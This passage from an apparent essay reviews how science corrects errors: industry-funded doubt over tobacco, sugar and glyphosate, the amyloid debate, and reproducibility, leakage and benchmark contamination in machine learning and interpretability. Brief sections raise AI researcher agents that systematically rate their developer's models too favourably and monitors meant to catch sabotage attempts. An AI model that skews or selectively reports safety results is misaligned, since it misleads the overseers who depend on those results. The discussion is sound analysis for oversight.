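The case of Alzheimer's disease is harder to classify because nobody has shown that the leading theory is wrong. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the build-up of a protein fragment called amyloid beta starts the process that destroys brain cells. Genetics provides its strongest support. Inherited mutations that increase the production of amyloid, or of its stickier forms, cause the disease at an early age, while a rare variant found in Iceland reduces production and protects against it.

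In 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that one form of amyloid beta caused memory loss in rats. Other researchers cited the paper more than 2,000 times. In 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found signs of manipulation in its images, and *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, eighteen years after publication. The manipulated images misled people who studied that form of amyloid, but the wider amyloid hypothesis was fourteen years older than the paper and did not depend on it.

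Drug trials have tested the amyloid hypothesis more directly, with mixed results. For about two decades, drugs meant to lower amyloid failed to slow Alzheimer's disease. Defenders could reply that a drug had removed too little amyloid, targeted the wrong form or been given too late, and some of these replies were reasonable. In a trial reported in 2022, with 1,795 participants, patients on the antibody lecanemab declined by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 for those on placebo. US regulators have since fully approved lecanemab and a similar drug, donanemab. Both can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit.

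The trials suggest that amyloid contributes to the disease, but the effect is so small that there may be other causes, which the field may have neglected. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that scientists with rival ideas had struggled for years to get grants and publish papers. Each decisive test in this field takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an early preference for one theory is slow and expensive to undo.

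### Cheap tests and new claims

| Claim | How long it lasted | What a decisive test needed | Who wanted the answer | Was a rival answer available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostwald's ammonia | Months | One chemist, iron wire and hydrogen | BASF, which would have paid for the process | Yes, nitrogen in the iron |
| Cold fusion | Months | Electrolysis cells and careful measurement | Rival laboratories and energy funders | Yes, measurement error |
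| LK-99 | Four weeks | Common chemicals and a furnace | Physicists hoping to be first | Yes, copper sulfide |
| 48 chromosomes | 33 years | Cultured cells and a way to spread chromosomes | Few people before 1959 | Yes, a count of 46 |
| Fixed continents | About 50 years after Wegener's proposal | Ocean surveys by ship | Navies, for other reasons | Yes, from 1912 |
| Candidate genes | 15 to 20 years | Genetic data from tens of thousands of people | Geneticists outside the field | Yes, many genes with tiny effects |
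| Amyloid hypothesis | Unsettled | Long trials with thousands of patients | Drug companies and patients | Several, none established |

The speed of correction in these cases tracks the cost of a decisive test more closely than the availability of a rival answer. Geologists had the right answer, continental drift, for half a century before they accepted it. In most of the slow cases, the evidence that settled the question came from the work of people with other purposes, such as navies that wanted maps of the sea floor or researchers who built medical databases to study many diseases. A field that cannot afford its own decisive test may have to wait for someone else to build the equipment.

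However, the difficulty of a test is easier to judge in hindsight. In 1930 no geologist could have estimated how much work it would take to do the survey that would settle the question of continental drift, because nobody knew that the sea floor had magnetic stripes. The chromosome count is also a partial exception, since the wrong number survived for a few years after the test became easy.

Another difference may matter as much: all three quick corrections rejected a new claim that contradicted what most experts believed. In the slow cases, the chromosome count and the fixed continents were established beliefs, and the candidate genes soon became one. Surprise is reason enough for scientists to test a claim they doubt, but they rarely retest what is in textbooks. These cases cannot separate this explanation from ease of testing, because none of them involves an established belief that was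 easy to test from the start. But both explanations suggest checking a result before other projects adopt it, which a developer could require of its AI researchers.

### Practical use and controlled conditions

Von Hippel attributes the quick correction of Ostwald's error to two features of chemistry. Its results had practical uses, so BASF could not ignore the fact that his process made no ammonia. Chemists also control their conditions closely. If two of them use the same temperature, pressure and catalyst and get different results, one of them has made a mistake. A psychologist or economist whose finding fails to replicate can usually point to some difference in the setting.

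His own second example shows that practical use can come too late. In the 1920s Haber tried to extract gold from seawater to pay Germany's war reparations. His laboratory developed a method that would have been profitable at 65 micrograms of gold per litre, the concentration suggested by an 1878 article. In 1923 he went to sea and found less than a ten-thousandth of that. Practical use exposed the error only after Haber had spent years on the method and his backers had built him a laboratory on an ocean liner.

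Medicine is a harder test for the explanation. It has obvious practical uses, and people care intensely about the results, but it was slow to correct its account of peptic ulcers. In the 1980s many doctors gave patients recovering from heart attacks drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs made the heartbeats more regular, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average follow-up of about ten months, versus 26 of 743 on placebo.

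Years of use had not revealed that the drug was causing deaths, because a death after a heart attack looks the same whether the disease or the drug caused it. Doctors also saw the drug succeed at what they could measure. Practical use therefore corrects an error only if the failure is visible and people can tell what caused it. Unlike an empty ammonia tank, a few extra deaths among very sick patients do not meet these conditions, and neither do many false claims about AI safety.

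Controlled conditions do not guarantee correction either. Biologists who counted chromosomes could control nearly everything about their slides, but they lacked a reason to count again. Cold fusion and LK-99 suggest that the prospect of practical value can give researchers a reason to repeat a test long before anyone builds a product. Von Hippel's two conditions are probably best understood as ways to make a test informative and to make somebody want to run it, and a field can sometimes do both in other ways.

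### Leading scientists and crowded fields

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had survived.

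After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but tended not to build on the star's work. The increase was largest, at about 38%, among papers that later reached the top 1% by citations.

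Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly, since hardly any sat on the panels that review federal grant applications. Azoulay and his colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field. This explanation fits the finding that outsiders' papers rose by about 18% in the subfields of the better-funded half of the stars, but by only 1% in those of the other half.

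None of this shows that the star scientists were wrong, because a subfield can change direction without correcting an error. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they must have published less on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on society ambiguous and warn against applying the result outside the life sciences. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. Planck was therefore at most half right, though deference to a leading scientist seems to keep out some ideas, often ones good enough to attract attention later.

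The number of papers may have a similar effect. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and correlated each ranking with the following year's, with 1 meaning an identical order. The correlation was 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received the same number of citations each year, while those just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year.

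In small fields, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, it typically took less than a year, and fewer papers got there. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too much to read fall back on famous papers, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, they crowd one another out before any can gain a following.

Chance may explain part of the difference in turnover. The yearly citation count of a paper that averages 10 citations will vary by about a third through chance, while that of a paper averaging 1,000 will vary by about 3%, so rankings would be steadier in large fields even if researchers there changed their minds just as often. A stable set of leading papers may also be a sign that they are right. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, although the effect of field size remained when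 they allowed for the passage of time. The finding is still a reason for caution about using AI to multiply research output, because publishing more papers does not bring more attention to the one that contains a correction.

### Errors that never became cases

The cases here are all famous, so they are not a representative sample. Historians remember Wegener because he was broadly right. Geologists have also rejected many ideas that were wrong, but few people write books about those, so his case alone cannot show that geologists were too sceptical in general. The sample also leaves out small errors that colleagues corrected in conversation.

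The most serious gap in the historical cases is the errors that nobody has found. Suppose a field makes 100 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each year researchers find 20% of the remaining easy ones and 1% of the remaining hard ones. After twenty years, they have found about 59. A historian who studied only those 59 would conclude that half had lasted less than four years. But 41 errors would remain uncorrected, and the median error among all 100 would have lasted almost eleven years.

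The bias also affects explanations of why errors get corrected. If every known case of correction involved a decisive test, that might be because tests correct errors, or because errors that no test can detect are never recorded. A developer that already plants errors to test its AI reviewers could avoid part of this problem by recording how long such errors remain in shared results, including those that no agent ever finds.

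## Industry-funded doubt: archives, reviews and models

Most of the people who delayed correction in the historical cases wanted the right answer, but a company whose product may be harmful profits from every year of disagreement. It only has to keep people unsure, which it can do without forging data or winning the argument. Krimsky (2018) lists lead, vinyl chloride, asbestos, drugs and tobacco among the products whose makers had to release internal documents in US lawsuits. Much of what historians know about how companies create doubt comes from such documents.

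### What the tobacco companies did and knew

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a leading medical journal published confirmation in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The public heard about it later, in December 1952, when *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours.

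In December 1953 the heads of six tobacco companies agreed on a response with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. John Hill persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the committee's real purpose was to make a nearly settled question look open. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts that in its first year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that promoted favourable research and questioned the rest.

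The tobacco companies had reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. A 1969 internal document from another company, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy: "Doubt is our product." The historian Robert Proctor, who draws on the industry's archives in *Golden Holocaust* (2011), describes much of the industry-funded research as a decoy.

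Scientists accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer despite the campaign. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates their acceptance to 1954. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report drew on 25 studies that compared lung cancer patients with other people. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* calculates from these studies that the odds of being a smoker were 5.4 times as high among the patients. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at about 11 times the rate of non-smokers.

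Public belief and regulation lagged behind, and it is hard to say how much of the lag the companies caused. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was also common among doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave politicians a lot of money, so change might have been slow anyway. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a legal settlement in 1998 dissolved the research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, and two similar bodies.

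### How companies keep a question open

One way to create doubt is to fund sound research on something else. Oreskes and Conway describe how the tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was true, but it also gave cigarette makers another cause of lung cancer to point to.

The sugar industry used a similar approach to tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* traces it through internal documents from the 1960s and early 1970s. The industry could not deny that sugar damages teeth, so it promoted research that would let people go on eating it, such as research on a vaccine against decay and enzymes to break up dental plaque. When a US government institute planned a national programme against tooth decay in 1971, its first request for research proposals incorporated 78% of a report that the industry had submitted.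 Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, had joined the tobacco committee in 1954.

Companies can also leave unwelcome results unpublished. In 1970 the sugar foundation stopped funding a rat study after early results suggested a possible link between sugar and bladder cancer. The industry's trade association has since said that the study was late and over budget. That may be true, but whatever the reason, the results were never published.

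A company may not need to influence any researcher if some already use methods that suit its interests. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that certain heart drugs were deadly, some researchers studied whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, and others studied whether patients survived. Drug companies funded the heartbeat studies.

In ghostwriting, company staff write a paper and academics put their names to it. Sismondo, who studies the drug industry, argues in *Cultures of Trial and Error* that such papers are part of a larger system in which companies also design the trials and pay prominent doctors to repeat the results. This makes correction slower and often partial, because the companies that produced the error also influence what later reviewers can find. Ghostwriting also makes a field look more independent than it is. If one company office drafts five reviews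 for five professors, readers will take them for five independent opinions, though they may all reflect the same one.

Finally, a company can demand certainty before anyone acts. Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the maker of the lead additive in petrol, argued from 1925 that the industry would withdraw the additive if someone proved actual harm. His industry-funded laboratory then did most of the research on the question for about forty years. He found lead even in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that a certain amount in the body was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had built an exceptionally clean laboratory to measure the age of the Earth, estimated that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

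How much proof a decision needs depends on how much damage each possible mistake would do. Kehoe's standard sounds scientific but doesn't account for this. If leaving a harmful product on sale does ten times as much damage as withdrawing a safe one, withdrawal is the better choice when the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 11.

### One biased researcher, or none

In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a biased agent to Zollman's model network of medical researchers. The agent never changes his mind, and his results tend to favour the worse treatment. The honest researchers never settle on the truth, because results against the better treatment keep arriving however confident they become in it.

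Holman and Bruner's remedies include letting researchers choose whom to trust, so that an honest researcher can ignore results that are very unlikely given what she already believes. This works better when each study is large, because chance is then less likely to explain a strange result. It also helps if honest researchers share their results widely with one another, though Zollman found the opposite for communities without a biased member. The drawback is that she will also ignore an honest colleague whose surprising result is correct.

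Holman and Bruner use a second model in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) to argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it, provided that researchers use different methods and the community rewards success. Suppose that 20% of laboratories use a method that tends to favour a company's product, and the company's grants let them each publish twice as much as the others. If each generation of new laboratories adopts methods in proportion to the papers published with them, the odds that a laboratory uses the favourable method double every generation. After four generations the odds have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, so 80% of laboratories then use it.

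Holman and Bruner found that independent funding makes the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In the example, this might happen because a public funder that rewards productive laboratories would give most of its money to those that the company had made productive.

### Real data, wrong conclusion

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, a propagandist tries to mislead policymakers without interfering with the scientists they rely on. The policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that happens to favour the worse option. In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

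In a simpler case, suppose that a chemical causes an illness, and researchers study pairs of people, one exposed to the chemical and one not, in which exactly one person fell ill. If the chemical were harmless, the exposed person would be the sick one in 50% of pairs, but the true figure is 60%. A hundred laboratories study ten pairs each, and in about 17 of these studies the exposed person is, by chance, the sick one in fewer than half of the pairs. The manufacturer then publicizes those 17 studies.

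| What a reader sees | Pairs | Exposed person was the sick one | Effect on the odds that the chemical is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 studies | 1,000 | 60% | Multiplied by about 560 million |
| The 17 favourable studies | 170 | 36% | Divided by about 540,000 |

A reader who was 90% sure of the harm, and who takes the 17 studies at face value, ends up thinking its probability is about 1 in 60,000, even though every number she saw was real. A study picked at random from the 100 typically raises the odds of harm by only about 22%, so she would have to read 66 of them to cancel out the manufacturer's selection, assuming she does not notice when she counts a study twice.

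Larger studies would protect her. If ten laboratories had studied 100 pairs each, there would have been an 84% chance that the manufacturer had nothing to send. Knowing how many studies exist would also protect her. If the chemical were harmless, about 38 of the 100 small studies would have favoured the manufacturer. The manufacturer could find only 17, which is evidence of harm.

In the simulations, adding more scientists can make matters worse if each policymaker still listens to the same number of them, because the extra studies give the propagandist more results that are misleading by chance. A propagandist who runs his own experiments and hides unfavourable results does best by dividing the work into the smallest possible studies. Long scientific debates, which protect good ideas in Zollman's model, can give a propagandist more time. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reports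 one study from each side slows the public's movement towards the truth, though in the model he doesn't stop it.

The policymakers, like the readers in Nissen and colleagues' model of publication bias, never account for the filtering. Real officials are often more suspicious, but they can't tell from suspicion alone how many studies are missing.

### How funding relates to results

The best summary of the evidence for medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. Its latest edition, from 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

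| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times as often | 1.05 to 1.50 |

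If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The difference is substantial, but a sponsored result is still evidence. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be much use because it rests on only four papers.

The sponsored studies were no worse on standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something that quality checklists do not measure, such as the choice of a weak rival drug for comparison. Part of the gap may also be innocent, because companies prefer to test products that they expect to work. That would not explain the weaker agreement between results and conclusions, which suggests that some sponsored authors presented their findings more favourably than the results justified. The review's search ended in 2015, so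 it may not describe newer trials well.

### The glyphosate review

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, and its active ingredient, glyphosate. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The paper came to be among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate, and regulators relied on it. In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's emails public. In one, an employee planning a new paper suggested that "we would be keeping the cost down by us doing the writing", with outside scientists editing and signing it. The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

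Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal retracted the review only in late 2025, although the evidence had been public in a court file for eight years. Meanwhile, other authors had kept citing the review without criticism, according to a study by Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, who in July 2025 asked the journal to act. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, said that it was the first complaint to reach him and that the retraction could have happened in 2017. His investigation took a month.

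The retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) quotes in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, cites concerns about uncredited Monsanto writers, possible undisclosed payments, and conclusions about cancer based entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies. Van den Berg said that the retraction takes no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions". In July 2026 Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, more than 60 researchers in all, demanded that the retraction be reversed in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. They argue that nobody has found a scientific flaw in the review, and that regulators who later had access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Christopher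 Borgert discussed his consulting for Monsanto and Bayer in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). Another signatory, Helmut Greim, led one of two further glyphosate papers that a different publisher is investigating for ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Authors on both papers deny the charge.

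These ties do not make the group's argument wrong, and the group is right that ghostwriting does not show a conclusion to be false. But readers thought the review gave them three independent experts' judgement of Monsanto's data. If Monsanto's staff did much of the writing, the review was closer to the company's judgement of its own data.

Whether glyphosate causes cancer remains an open question. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, says that researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses in November 2026 that link it to cancer. Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably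 Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the analyses contain no new data and do not support much of a link.

### When the company is right

Companies also correct academic errors, as BASF did with Ostwald's ammonia. In 2012 scientists from the drug company Amgen reported that they had tried to confirm 53 landmark findings in cancer biology and succeeded with only six. Amgen wanted to know which findings could lead to drugs, so it had a strong reason to get the right answer. But it did not identify the findings that had failed, so other laboratories did not know which ones to stop relying on.

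Academics have interests too. Borgert argues that university toxicologists win grants and publish papers by finding harms, and have little to gain from a thorough study that finds none. This is ordinary publication bias, and in research on chemicals it would push results in the opposite direction from company money. Nobody has measured both biases on the same question, so we can't conclude that they cancel out.

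People can also use a charge of bias to dismiss good work. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for its trial, even when the trial was rigorous. Anyone who had rejected Hueper's work because of its tobacco money would have been wrong about asbestos.

The committee behind the 1964 Surgeon General's report handled industry-funded research well. Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The committee set them aside because they compared employees, who tend to be healthier than average, with the general population, and did not record which workers smoked. Such defects count against a study whoever paid for it. Industry funding is a good reason to look harder for them and to ask which other studies the sponsor ran.

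### Developers who study their own models

AI developers fund, carry out and publish much of the safety research on their own products, so they have a similar conflict of interest. There is no archive of internal documents from which to judge how this conflict affects their results, but outsiders see a selected sample, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment illustrate. A developer whose AI agents can run a thousand small safety tests in a day will also have plenty of favourable results to choose from, even if it chooses in good faith. If it published the number of tests it ran along with the results it reports, readers could do the same calculation as in the chemical example.

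Some AI researchers could also resemble Holman and Bruner's biased agent by systematically judging their developer's models too favorably. Comparing agents' results on the same question could reveal the biased ones, but not if all the agents are copies of one model and share the bias.

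## The record of machine learning and alignment research in correcting itself

Automated alignment researchers would mostly do machine learning, which means training models, testing them and reporting the scores. Machine learning researchers can check one another more easily than psychologists or cancer biologists can. They can download each other's code and data and compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with known answers. Many experiments take hours on a rented computer. A method that seems useful can have thousands of users within weeks, and some of them will notice if it doesn't work. AI has made checking even easier. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from one conference.

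Researchers often withhold what others would need to reproduce their work. Many AI papers come without code, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the agents in that event. Even when code is shared, rerunning it is a weak check because it repeats any bugs. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that if nobody can get a result without the authors' code, the paper may have missed what made the method work. Its author, Edward Raff, had tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at their code and succeeded with 63.5%.

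### Early retests

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one such program ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events during training. When they split the ten results into two groups of five, the averages differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different methods. Three published software implementations of the same algorithm, with networks of the same size, scored about 1,900, 830 and 200 on the running task.

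Many papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, or reported only the best few. If scores follow a bell curve, an author who reports the best five of ten runs raises the reported average by about three quarters of a standard deviation without improving the method.

Unfair comparisons can have the same effect. In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, so that a search for one bird finds others of its species. Papers from the late 2010s often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that the real gains were marginal. One widely cited paper had tested its own method on a newer network than its rivals used. On a standard set of bird photographs, the newer network scored 48.7% before any training on that set, compared with 41.1% for the older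 one. In most papers, researchers also used accuracy on the test set to choose when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned each method on separate data, most performed about equally well.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined whether a decade of progress in image recognition was also partly an illusion. They built new test sets for two famous benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points, about as much as the field had gained in five years. But their ranking hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was roughly

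1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so models that had scored 80% and 70% would now score 68.6% and 57.5%.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched new images to old ones, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

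The old benchmark had therefore ranked models well, even though its scores depended heavily on how people had picked the images. That is less reassuring for safety research, where the score itself often matters more than the ranking. A developer needs to know whether a monitor catches 95% or 80% of sabotage attempts, not only that it is the best monitor available.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model's test score reflects information the model would not have in real use, usually because training and test data overlap. Suppose a hospital has four X-rays from each of 250 patients, half of whom have a disease. A researcher randomly assigns each X-ray to the training set with 80% probability and otherwise to the test set. Each test image then has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of coming from a patient who also has an image in the training set. A model that recognises patients it has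 seen but has learned nothing about the disease would score above 99% on this test and 50% on new patients. The researcher can prevent this by putting all of a patient's images in the same set.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by its latest update in May 2024. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only surveys that found a problem. The surveys' results vary widely. One in law found faults in 156 of 171 papers, and one in radiology found them in 16 of 62. Most of the affected papers apply machine learning to another science, so the list may reflect the mistakes of new users of the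 methods more than those of specialists.

Kapoor and Narayanan also rechecked research on predicting civil wars. Four prominent papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage that nobody could have caught by reading the papers, and the complex models' advantage disappeared after correction.

### Contaminated tests and a disputed leaderboard

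Language models learn from much of the public internet, including many benchmark questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured it by writing more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones lost little, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain most of the progress. Contamination can still make a benchmark unusable over time. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability it had helped create in 2024, after finding that leading models could recall some of the solutions and that many of the problems they failed had faulty tests.

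On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top score would, on average, have exceeded their true level by about two standard deviations of the measurement error.

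Arena, which runs the site, replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test several versions. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, so Arena's defence is fairly strong on this point. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought Arena's first replies had missed the main problem. Companies that can discard bad scores have a reason to game the test, and outsiders lose useful information about how well those companies are doing.

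A version of a model may also score well on Arena either by luck or because it has learned to please Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on it. Arena promised to mark retired models and to label some scores as provisional, but its list of planned changes did not include publishing the private scores.

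### Errors in conference papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 machine learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. It flagged an average of 3.8 per paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not explain all of the increase, because the number also rose in the first ten pages. Human readers confirmed 83% of the flags they checked, and GPT-5 found 60% of the errors the researchers had planted. If those rates hold generally, the 2025 papers had about eight mistakes each (5.9 × 0.83 / 0.60). Most of the mistakes it found were minor, but 31% of NeurIPS papers contained at least one that might affect how readers understood or used the results.

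Some papers cite work that does not exist. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers for a company that sells AI-detection software and confirmed at least 100 invented references. These appeared in 51 papers according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, and in at least 53 according to Fortune (2026), or about 1% of those scanned. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimated that about 5% had two or more references that were probably invented, but they also counted real titles with substantially wrong author lists.

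An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though the paper's result may still be correct. Checking references is cheap. In one scan, Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper, so a conference could check 5,000 papers for around $200.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can retract a flawed paper or attach a correction. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where readers of the original paper may never see the criticism. For example, a 2014 paper on representing documents as vectors has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Another researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked good only because its authors had badly tuned the standard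 algorithm. He posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it because he thought the field would not value one.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each criticised paper to the criticism. They consider the objection that good refutations already get published. One did win an award at NeurIPS, but they argue that reviewers are often indifferent to such work or have ties to the paper being criticised. A harder problem is that refutations can also be wrong. They cite a critique of a defence against manipulated images, in which the critics found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

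NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in 2025 but has adopted only part of it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, would become an official track of the December 2026 conference in Sydney. The track welcomes papers that report a failure to reproduce a result. However, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a separate journal must first accept the paper, the paper will not appear in the conference proceedings, and it may concern only work published since 2025, which rules out the 2014 paper on document vectors. The call also doesn't provide for linking a refutation to the paper it refutes, so readers of the original could still miss the correction.

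### Corrections within alignment and interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. It matters for alignment because it might reveal aims or knowledge that a model does not disclose. The table lists five claims from interpretability and alignment research that later work refuted or weakened.

| Claim | Published | Challenged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
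| A saliency method, guided backpropagation, shows what an image model relies on | December 2014 | October 2018 | 3 years 10 months |
| An exact formula gives the effect of picking the best of several answers | September 2020 | January 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| Locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows | December 2022 | December 2023 | 1 year |
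| Sparse autoencoders give useful access to a model's concepts | September 2023 | January to March 2025 | 16 to 18 months |

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, and separately trained models on random labels. An accurate explanation should change drastically in both cases. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, much as a program that only traces the edges of objects would. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Researchers had judged the maps largely by whether they looked sensible, and an object's outline can look sensible without explaining the model's answer.

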